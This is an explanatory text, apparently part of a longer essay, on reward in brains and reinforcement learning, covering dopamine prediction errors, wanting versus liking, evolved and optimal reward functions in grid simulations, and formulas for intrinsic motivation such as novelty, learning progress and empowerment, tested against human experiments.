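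Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) extended the prediction-error account by finding that dopamine neurons differ in how much they discount future rewards, as Technology Networks' *AI Algorithm Reveals How Our Brain Is Motivated* describes. If one neuron has a discount factor of 0.9 and another 0.5, a reward of 1 two steps away has a value of 0.81 for the first and 0.25 for the second. An immediate reward of 0.81 has a value of 0.81 for both. Together, the two values distinguish a large, late reward from a smaller, immediate one, which a single value cannot do.

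Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account significantly or to abandon it. They observe that dopamine mostly fits the simple model in tasks that model can solve, and that discrepancies appear when animals do something more complicated. Their review also covers evidence that dopamine contributes to learning without any reward.

### Wanting without liking

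None of these accounts equates dopamine with pleasure. That idea comes largely from early experiments in which animals electrically stimulated their own brains. Observers concluded that the electrodes had reached "pleasure centres", but the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that self-stimulation shows only that the animal wants the stimulation.

Berridge and Robinson measured pleasure separately from wanting by observing reactions of the face and mouth. Rats, like human babies, make rhythmic tongue movements when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. In an experiment published in 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson used a toxin to destroy most of the dopamine supply to rats' striatum. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats reacted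 to it normally. In 1998, Berridge and Robinson reported the same normal reactions in rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. These rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had been followed by illness, so at least one kind of learning about food still worked.

Experiments that raise dopamine support the same conclusion. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels. The mice ran to a sweet reward more readily than normal mice, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no extra pleasure. In contrast, injecting opioid drugs into small areas of the nucleus accumbens can increase pleasure reactions.

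Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because they use the words more narrowly than in everyday speech. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on an animal, and "liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction. Neither has to be conscious, which makes both easier to study in rats. But the tongue movements used to measure "liking" are only indirect evidence of what an animal feels.

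Wanting and pleasure may be less separate in people. On different days, Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks some of its effects, and a placebo. The first drug increased the pleasure they took in music and the second reduced it. Perhaps enjoying music depends more on expectation than enjoying sugar does. If so, dopamine should matter more for music.

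In RL terms, "wanting" is closest to value. Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed this link in 2003, because a cue attracts an animal to the extent that it predicts reward. The salt-deprived rats rushed to the stick, which suggests that this value must also depend on what the animal currently needs.

"Liking" has more in common with the reward signal. It arises when food is in the mouth, and it changes with need, as when very salty water becomes pleasant to a rat short of salt. But a reward signal has to drive learning, and the mice with stomach infusions learned to prefer a flavour without tasting the glucose, so "liking" is probably one of several things that contribute to reward. If so, a person can keep pursuing something that has stopped being pleasant, which is how Berridge and Robinson explain much of addiction.

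### Happiness and recent surprises

People can report their feelings, which gives another way to compare pleasure with the RL quantities. Robb Rutledge and colleagues, in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), asked 26 people to make a series of choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. Every few choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted the ratings with this formula:

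Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if the person chose that, and RPE is what the gamble paid minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part matters, and w₀ is the person's baseline. Here γ sets how quickly the effect of past events fades. If it is 0.5, an event from two trials ago has a quarter of its original effect.

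A gamble with an equal chance of £2 or nothing has an average payoff of £1, so winning gives an error of +1. If the lower payoff is £1 instead of nothing, the average is £1.50 and winning £2 gives an error of only +0.5. The fitted weight on errors was larger than the weight on average payoffs, so winning £2 should make people happier in the first gamble. The formula also worked for 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. Happiness depended much more on whether recent results had beaten expectations than on how much money people had accumulated.

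So momentary happiness, too, looks more like a prediction error than a reward. But the formula also includes guaranteed rewards and average payoffs, and it describes changes over minutes, not satisfaction with life. Bastien Blain and Rutledge (2020) later separated the chance of winning from the amount at stake, in a task where people had to learn the chances. Happiness depended on how surprising a win or loss was and not on the size of the reward, although the size did affect people's choices. Mood in such a task may therefore reflect how learning is going more than how much reward a person receives.

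### How well simple RL models predict human choices

Models of human learning usually assume that a person keeps one value for each option and corrects it after each reward using the prediction error. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 862 people. On each trial, a participant chose one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. The payouts drifted over 150 trials, so people had to keep learning.

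The researchers compared many RL models and kept the best one. They then replaced its parts with neural networks, which could learn any rule that fitted the data, and gradually gave the networks more information. The accuracy figures are for people whose choices were not used to train the models, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best RL model | 60.6% |
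| Same structure, but any rule for updating values | 60.8% |
| Can also use the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Can also use a flexible memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |

The network in the second row was free to learn a better rule for combining the old value with the new reward, but it learned almost the same one the RL model uses. So the RL model did badly because it reduced everything a person remembered about an option's rewards to one number, not because of its update formula. The last model did as well as a general-purpose neural network with none of these restrictions.

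Suppose two people have just won 60 points from the same option. One won 40 on the trial before, and the other won 80. A model that keeps a running average gives the option a higher value for the second person, so that person should be more likely to stay with it. In fact, people were more likely to stay when their payout had risen, as if they expected it to keep rising.

The best-fitting model turns each new reward directly into a value, in a way that depends on its memory of earlier rewards, without computing a prediction error. This is a serious problem for the usual models of human choice, but it does not rule out prediction errors in the brain. Parts of the model's memory still change step by step, rising slightly after large rewards and falling after small ones. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to all participants, and they accept that differences between people may have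 contributed to some of their conclusions.

Other studies support a larger role for memory. *Explicit memory representations in decisions from experience* reports that when researchers asked participants to ignore certain past outcomes, the participants' preferences changed accordingly. A person who had kept only a running average could not remove one outcome from it. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* applies the same type of model to tasks in which the better option changes. In these tasks, the version that used extra information about context best predicted human and primate choices.

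### Prediction errors without a single reward function

Evidence that the brain learns from prediction errors does little to show that a person has one reward function, because it concerns how the brain's estimates change. Eckstein and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour regardless of how they played, so points earned them no extra money, yet people still learned to win points. The experimenters defined points as reward in their models, but the models don't explain why a person would care about points.

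Some prediction errors do not need a reward function. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons that respond when one reward unexpectedly replaces another of similar value, which is an error in predicting the reward's identity rather than its value.

Even errors about reward could come from several separate learners. Beren Millidge and colleagues proposed a model in which different dopamine neurons help to learn separate values for different kinds of reward, such as food and water. The animal adds them up when it has to choose, and its needs set the weights m:

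V = m(food) × V(food) + m(water) × V(water)

Suppose a stream has a water value of 0.8 and a berry bush has a food value of 0.9, and neither offers anything else. If a thirsty animal gives water a weight of 1 and food a weight of 0.2, the stream is worth 0.8 and the bush 0.18. Once the animal has drunk and grown hungry, the weights swap, and it prefers the bush without having learned anything new. The animal learns all its values from prediction errors, but never from one overall reward that combines food and water.

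One can always write a single reward function by including hunger and thirst in the state, so doing this reveals little about how the brain learns. A human brain might combine food, company and points into one number before learning from them, or it might learn about each separately and combine them only when it has to choose. A task that offers only points can't show which is true, because it has only one kind of reward.

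## Evolution as the source of primary reward

Natural selection is the obvious candidate for explaining why food, company or a new place is rewarding in the first place, which recordings of dopamine neurons do not explain. Animals that found eating rewarding left more descendants than animals that did not, and their descendants inherited the trait. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines this idea precisely enough to simulate it.

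### The optimal reward function

The definition starts from fitness, a score F for an agent's whole life, which in nature would be its reproductive success. It also needs a learner with a fixed algorithm, fixed senses and a fixed memory, and a range of environments in which that learner might find itself. Give the learner a reward function r and let it live in one of these environments. Its life produces a history h of everything it observed and did, and the history has a fitness F(h). The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

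r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here "argmax" means the r that gives the largest value, and E is the average over environments and chance events within each life. The learner learns only from the rewards that r assigns and never receives F.

The definition involves two searches, one inside the other. The outer search compares reward functions, and in nature it takes place over generations. The inner search takes place within a single life, as the animal tries out behaviour and learns what brings reward. Singh and colleagues expect the outer search to capture whatever is the same in every environment, such as the fact that food nourishes. The location of food varies between environments, so each animal has to learn it.

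The candidate reward functions always include a fitness-based one, which gives reward only for events that count towards fitness. If fitness is the number of children, this function gives a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward function cannot do worse than the fitness-based one, because the search includes it. The experiments tested whether some other function does better.

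### Two boxes in a grid

The main experiment takes place in a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, giving six possible placements, and they stay there throughout an agent's life. A closed box normally contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step, after which it is hungry again.

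Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each one gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box positions. In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh and colleagues list the best functions they found:

| Agent's state | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
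|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

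In both versions, the best reward function favors opening a box as well as eating. Opening a box brings a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when food is always available, and a smaller penalty (−0.01 instead of −0.05) when food comes only in the second half. The smaller penalty still attracts the agent because an RL agent responds to how an outcome compares with the alternatives.

Rewarding the agent for opening boxes is most useful when the boxes start out empty. A fitness-based reward is then −0.01 at every step of the first half, whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing about boxes. An agent with the best reward function spends that time opening boxes and learns how to get to them. When food appears at step 10,000, this agent starts eating at close to its full rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still has to discover that boxes lead to food.

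The reward values also explain why the agent does best to run back and forth, opening each box in turn. When food is available throughout, opening a box and eating from it earns 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the other box is open, but only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if the other box is closed. Running back and forth also brings in more food, since an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other one is usually shorter. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Too much reward for opening boxes would be harmful, though. With some of the 54,000 reward functions, agents kept both boxes open for longer than with the best one, but they missed meals.

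### A reward that depends on memory

In 2010, Singh and colleagues added a second experiment, in which the reward depends on the agent's internal state. Three short dead-end corridors lie side by side, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when it is on the worm's square.

This agent is a model-based learner that plans its route afresh at every step. Its weakness is that it treats its current observation as all there is to know, and so forgets which corridors it has just checked. Its model goes on predicting food in places where it once found some. The candidate reward functions had two parts:

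r = β₁ × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after two steps gives a second term of 0.5, and repeating it after 50 steps gives 0.98. If β₂ is positive, the agent gets more reward for actions it has not recently taken in the same state.

| Reward function | Weight on eating, β₁ | Weight on not repeating, β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
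|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent that wandered at random. It got stuck where its model wrongly predicted food. The best reward function weighted eating only about a seventh as much as variety. Without any weight on eating, though, the agent would have had no reason to eat a worm it found.

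Engineers sometimes speed up learning with "shaping rewards", extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged and lose their influence as the agent learns. These would not have solved the problem, because this agent has to keep exploring all its life.

### Why a limited learner needs other rewards

An agent can eat more when eating is a small part of its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain this by the learner's limits. They used the same corridors but made the worm visible, and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. Reaching and eating the worm takes up to eight steps, and an agent that planned at least that far ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. An agent that could not plan at all moved at random, so changing its reward made no difference. Agents between these extremes did better with an added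 reward for variety, which in some cases helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

A good reward function does not always fully make up for an agent's limitation. With the worm hidden again, Sorg and colleagues compared the forgetful agent with one that remembered where it had looked. The forgetful agent ate 0.075 worms per step with the best reward function, while the agent that remembered ate 0.115.

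Animals are limited in similar ways. A person whose only reward came at the birth of a child would get very few rewards, and would starve before learning that eating helped to produce them. Avoiding death is even harder to learn from fitness alone. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) point out that individuals cannot learn from their own death, and conclude that they need an innate fear of predators. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but an agent without this understanding would leave more descendants if it also valued eating and sex in themselves.

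This makes it risky to infer an evolutionary purpose from a human drive. A drive's strength depends partly on how much the activity helped reproduction and partly on what the animal could not work out by itself. In the corridors, eating alone determined fitness but provided only a small part of the reward.

In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, an agent's sensors could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room, so its plans for crossing the room kept failing. The best reward function penalised places where the agent's predictions were often wrong. With this reward, the agent took the longer route around the room and ate more than six times as much as an agent rewarded only for eating. It avoided the room because it was bad at finding its way through, but an observer might wrongly suppose that there was something dangerous inside.

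A reward function that did well on average across past environments may do badly in a new one, so a drive can persist after it has stopped helping anyone reproduce.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues use the framework to argue that intrinsic and extrinsic reward have the same origin. They begin with the evidence that intrinsic reward is primary. Barto, Singh and Lewis note in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much chance to associate exploring with food or comfort. Exploration also stays rewarding without any such pairing, whereas a secondary reward would fade. Rats will cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar space, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

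This is good evidence that some curiosity is inborn, but not that an inborn reward motivates everything people do for its own sake. People might learn to enjoy chess, for example.

Selection can favour a reward for any activity that raises fitness, however indirectly. Eating and play can both become rewarding in this way, though neither is itself reproductive success. Singh and colleagues observe that even sex only predicts reproductive success, although more directly than childhood play does. They conclude that no sharp line separates extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. People call a reward extrinsic when its link to fitness is fairly direct, and intrinsic when the link is remote.

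The common origin is plausible, but directness does not match how people, including Singh and colleagues, use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In one experiment in their 2009 paper, only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Singh and colleagues call this an extrinsic reward for water, and they call the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Yet opening a full box comes one step before eating, while a drink only makes a later meal possible. If the labels depended on directness, they should be swapped, at least when the boxes contain food from the start.

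Paid work is also hard to explain with the continuum, which describes only primary rewards, because money is a secondary reward. The framework may explain why both food and play are rewarding, but psychologists need a different distinction to tell whether someone paints for pleasure or for money.

### How much the simulations show

The simulations show that a reward function can outperform one based on fitness. They are weaker evidence about what evolution produced, partly because the search was small. The 54,000 functions allow about five possible values for each of the seven combinations of hunger and box positions, and Singh and colleagues chose those values after some experience with the task. They also set the chance of a box closing so that running between boxes would benefit the agent. In the corridors, they included the variety term because they expected it to help.

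The experiment's design also partly determined the division of labour between evolution and learning. None of the 54,000 reward functions could take the agent's location into account, so the agent had to learn where the boxes were, and the experiment could not have produced a different division. The division still makes sense, because a reward for standing in one particular corner would help in only three of the six placements.

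The experimenters also defined fitness themselves. They tested every candidate reward function, scored it by meals eaten, and picked the best. Natural evolution has no explicit score, and *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated evolution without one. Its agents gained energy from food and spent it on moving. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but had to learn how to behave from scratch. The reward function had one weight for food and one for effort, and both began close to zero.

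After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all agents in all five runs had a positive reward for food. The reward for effort became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two, which seems wasteful. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive reward for effort gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food. When food was so plentiful that agents lived about 19 times as long, the rewards hardly evolved. So selection without a fitness score can produce a sensible reward for food, but the same conditions do not always produce the same reward function.

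The differences were greater when the environment included other animals. Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let prey and predators evolve together. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which works like fear. In two of the five standard runs, however, most prey evolved a positive one, together with a strong reward for seeing other prey. In one run, the prey split into two lineages, one that stayed in groups and one that fled from predators. The two coexisted for around three million steps before the fleeing lineage became more numerous.

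When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls, the agents evolved an attraction to the pitfalls in all five runs that did not end in extinction. Falling into one took away ten times as much energy as a piece of food supplied. The attraction probably evolved because food collected around the pitfalls, which made going near them worth the risk. If humans had a drive like this, anyone who assumed that we are attracted to what is good for us would wrongly conclude that the object of the drive was good for us.

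When animals live among others, there may be no single best reward function, because the evolutionary success of each one depends on which others are common. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the related argument that reward functions keep evolving and have no clear fixed point.

### Learned reward functions

Later engineers still searched for reward functions, but they replaced exhaustive search, which is impractical for large problems. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusted the reward function while the agent was running, in small steps that seemed likely to improve the designer's score. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended this approach to reward functions that take in complex observations. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes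 work that evolved reward formulas simple enough for people to read, for video games and simulated robots.

This research shows that the framework is useful well beyond small grids. However, these gradient methods model natural selection less closely than the original search did, because they use the designer's score to decide how to change the reward. Genetic mutations arise without that guidance, and selection then acts on the animals that carry them.

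### Evolution without an objective

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) questions the idea of an optimum more directly. It responds to a 2024 paper by David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan, which criticised RL researchers for defining the environment carefully but not the agent, treating learning as a search for a solution, and assuming that maximising a single reward can express any goal.

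Hamidi and Deacon reply that evolution has no objective. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce, and meeting this one condition can produce many abilities, such as flight, sight and hearing, without a separate target for each. They borrow Herbert Simon's word "satisfice", which means to do well enough instead of as well as possible.

This criticism of the "argmax" in the formula is fair, but it weakens the underlying argument less, because Singh and colleagues say they are interested in reward functions that do better than others, not in absolute optimality. Hamidi and Deacon's condition also omits differences in the number of offspring. Two animals may both survive to reproduce, but if one leaves five offspring and the other leaves two, the reward function of the first will tend to spread. The criticism applies more strongly to the assumption that human drives must be the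 best possible solution to some ancestral problem.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution cannot explain why agents exist at all, since selection needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for that explanation in the physics of how living things stay alive, which brings their view close to the homeostatic account of reward. They suggest that something like natural selection may also occur within a single brain, where patterns of neural activity compete and copy themselves. If some of those patterns worked as reward functions, a person could acquire new ones within a lifetime. They admit that such mechanisms are hypothetical.

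All of this work assumes that animals learn from reward. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that evolution can gradually make reward less important for learning. At first, reward guides each generation towards useful behaviour. A mutation then lets some other information affect learning, and selection keeps the change if it helps. Over many such changes, the species comes to learn the same behaviour faster and with less reward. If this happened among our ancestors, some of the things people learn most easily may depend very little on reward.

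## Curiosity, play and competence as intrinsic reward

In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would spend hours on mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward. Barto describes a related experiment in which monkeys practised on a complicated latch until they could open it without a mistake. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) mentions a 1955 finding that animals will learn a response even if all it does is switch on a light. Psychologists posited intrinsic motivation to explain such behaviour, as well as why rats cross electrified grids and infants explore almost from birth.

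Hull's theory could explain this behaviour only by treating puzzles and new places as secondary rewards, but their appeal doesn't depend on earlier pairing with food and doesn't fade without it. A secondary reward can fade quickly. In the example of the mouse and the cheese, five trials without cheese would reduce the tone's value from 0.875 to about 0.03. The infants are the stronger evidence that no earlier pairing is needed, because a grown rat may have found a lot of food by exploring.

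Harlow responded by adding a "manipulation drive" to Hull's list. Others added a drive for activity, because animals will also learn in order to get access to a running wheel. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not drives in Hull's sense, because no bodily need lies behind them and no single act ends them as a meal ends hunger. An exploration drive can also discourage exploration. If reward is a fall in drive, the animal loses reward when an unfamiliar room raises the drive, and at best regains the same amount by looking around. With any discounting of later reward, it would do better to avoid the room.

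White proposed that exploration, play and manipulation all serve competence, which he defined as the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Other psychologists studied how much stimulation animals prefer. In 1957, Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes along one loop and vertical stripes along the other. To a running rat, horizontal stripes look constant, while vertical ones flicker past. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but few switched the other way. Dember and Earl concluded that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that this preferred level rises with experience.

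### Five formulas for curiosity

An RL agent needs a numerical reward at every step, which "slightly more complex" does not provide. Computer scientists have proposed many formulas, and five are especially common. In these formulas, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Logarithms are base 2, so the results are in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

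A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states where it has spent little time:

r = −log p(s′)

Here p(s′) is the share of the agent's past time spent in that state. A state where the agent has spent half its time is worth 1 bit, and one where it has spent 1/32 of its time is worth 5 bits.

Prediction error, also called surprise, rewards the agent for events that its model of the world considered unlikely:

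r = −log p(s′ | s, a)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the model gave to s′ before the agent acted. Unlike the reward prediction error δ, this error concerns which state comes next, whether or not that state brings any reward, and the agent receives the error itself as a reward. An event can also be novel without being surprising. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Novelty is not surprise* that a person may be certain which action leads to a place they have never visited.

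Information gain rewards the agent for changing its model:

r = Σ p_old log(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and after the latest observation. If the observation doesn't change these probabilities, every ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) use these versions of novelty, surprise and information gain in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*.

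Learning progress rewards the agent for getting better at something:

r = recent success rate − earlier success rate

An agent that gets four of its first eight guesses right and six of the next eight earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

Empowerment measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next:

E(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term measures how varied the next state could be, and the second measures how uncertain it remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in the middle of a grid that can move in four directions. The four possible next squares make the first term 2 bits, and knowing the move makes the second term zero, so the agent's empowerment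 is 2 bits.

### A screen full of noise

Suppose a room contains a screen and a lamp with an on/off switch. Each second, the screen shows one of 16 patterns, chosen at random. After a long time in the room, the five rewards are as follows.

| Intrinsic reward | Screen | Lamp | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.2 bits | 4.2 bits | Spends 89% of its time at the screen |
| Prediction error | 4 bits | 0 | Watches the screen for ever |
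| Information gain | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Loses interest in both |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | Loses interest in both |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1 bit | Stays by the lamp |

The novelty seeker favors the screen because it has more states. If the agent divides its time equally between the screen and the lamp, each pattern appears 1/32 of the time and gives a reward of 5 bits, while each state of the lamp appears a quarter of the time and gives 2 bits. The agent therefore shifts toward the screen until all 18 states are equally common, which means spending 16/18 of its time there. This result depends on how the agent defines its states. If it treated all the patterns as a single state called "noise", the screen would lose its advantage.

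An agent that seeks prediction errors will keep watching a random sequence of 16 equally likely patterns indefinitely, because even a perfect model can give the next pattern a probability of only 1/16. Machine learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

The same patterns soon give almost no reward to the agent that seeks information gain. If it starts as though it had already seen each pattern once, the first pattern it actually sees gives about 0.025 bits. After 1,600 patterns, another one gives about 0.000004 bits, because it barely changes the agent's estimates. The agent that seeks learning progress will guess the next pattern correctly one time in 16 on average, however long it practises, though a lucky streak might briefly look like progress.

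Empowerment is zero at the screen because the patterns do not depend on what the agent does. Both terms in the formula are 4 bits, so they cancel. At the lamp, the agent can choose between two outcomes, so empowerment is 1 bit. But the agent could stay by the lamp forever without learning anything more, so avoiding noise is not enough to make an agent curious.

### Learning progress in people

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes a guessing game in which participants chose among four families of monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth family's preferences were random, much like the noisy screen. After practising with each family, participants had 250 free choices among them. The researchers analysed data from 382 people, about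 half of whom they had told to learn as much as they could for a test. Everyone got $1 regardless of performance.

The people who expected a test spent 37% of their time on the random family, more than on any other. Those who did not expect a test spent 23% of their time on it and 33% on the easiest family. The instruction to learn therefore led many people to work on the random family, which nobody could learn.

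Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

U = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

The researchers calculated both quantities from a person's last 15 guesses about that family. They compared models using AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The formula with both terms had an average AIC of 492, against 693 for random choice. It had the best score for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the rest. On average, it beat each person's next-best model by about 22 points.

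This shows that learning progress helps predict choices, but not that most people seek it. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Progress must therefore have made a family less attractive to many participants.

Among people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly avoided families they already did well at. Ten and colleagues conclude that following progress keeps people away from impossible tasks. Ability could also explain part of the difference, because people experience progress on the hardest rule only if they are starting to understand it.

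Two other studies support a role for learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that adults stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were learning more from it, and that their next choice depended on both expected progress and novelty. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar influence of both factors in 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding.

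Researchers still dispute the formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that it should ignore the sign, so that getting worse counts as much as getting better. This would draw a learner back to a skill it was forgetting. It would also make noise slightly more attractive, since unlucky streaks would count along with lucky ones. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the possible versions.

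### Novelty in an unpredictable environment

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested novelty, surprise and information gain against each other in a larger environment. Each of its 61 states was a picture, and people moved between them by clicking one of three discs. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and wrong turns led to traps. At the fourth picture, one disc led into a set of 50 pictures that followed one another at random. One disc in this set always led back to the path.

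The 57 participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the design made two of them practically impossible to reach. Each participant found the same goal every time, and its value varied between participants. Someone who found the 2-franc goal had reason to keep looking for a better one, while someone who found the 4-franc goal did not.

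People with less valuable goals searched for longer and spent more of that time in the random part (both correlations with goal value were about −0.5). The 2-franc group searched as long in later rounds as in earlier ones. Even some people who had found 4 francs went back to the random pictures. Being lost does not fully explain this, because 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

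An RL model that rewarded novelty as well as money described most participants best, and a model that used information gain came second. The novelty model predicted over 40% of choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for random guessing. It had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it as a summary of the data, not as a confirmed account of how people think.

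The experiment is good evidence that people explore as novelty seekers would, but weaker evidence that novelty is rewarding in itself, because visiting unfamiliar places is also a sensible way to look for a hidden prize. People explored more when more money might be available, and the model allowed the weight on novelty to change depending on which goal they had already found. Xu and colleagues found that novelty also explained behaviour best in a similar task without the random part. They accept that seeking uncertainty might suit people better if their task were to draw an accurate map.

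This may also explain why people in the monster game spent so long on the random family when they expected a test. In both experiments, people were most drawn to noise when they had an outside reason to think there was something to find.

### Empowerment in a creative game

Games that people play without a prize better show what they do for its own sake. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover others, such as lava from earth and fire. The game has 720 elements in all.

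Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can lead to. This definition is simpler than the entropy formula but follows the same idea of gaining more options. For example, combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads to only one. Since players cannot know all the recipes, the researchers used neural networks to estimate which combinations would seem promising.

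They then compared each combination that a player chose with a random one that was also available. The coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had seldom used. But empowering combinations are also more likely to work, so players might just have been looking for success. To check, the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. Empowerment still predicted choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08.

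Players were more likely to continue after discovering an empowering element (coefficient 0.41) and less likely to after recent successes as such (−0.31). This separately supports the idea that gaining options was itself rewarding.

Brändle and colleagues also made two smaller versions of the game, in which they paid players for new elements. One had ordinary names and pictures, and the other had the same recipes but nonsense names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30 among the 97 people who played the ordinary version and −0.05 among the 98 who played the scrambled one. The second group may have wanted options just as much, but people can only pursue empowerment if they know enough about the world to predict it, and these players had no way to guess which elements would provide options.

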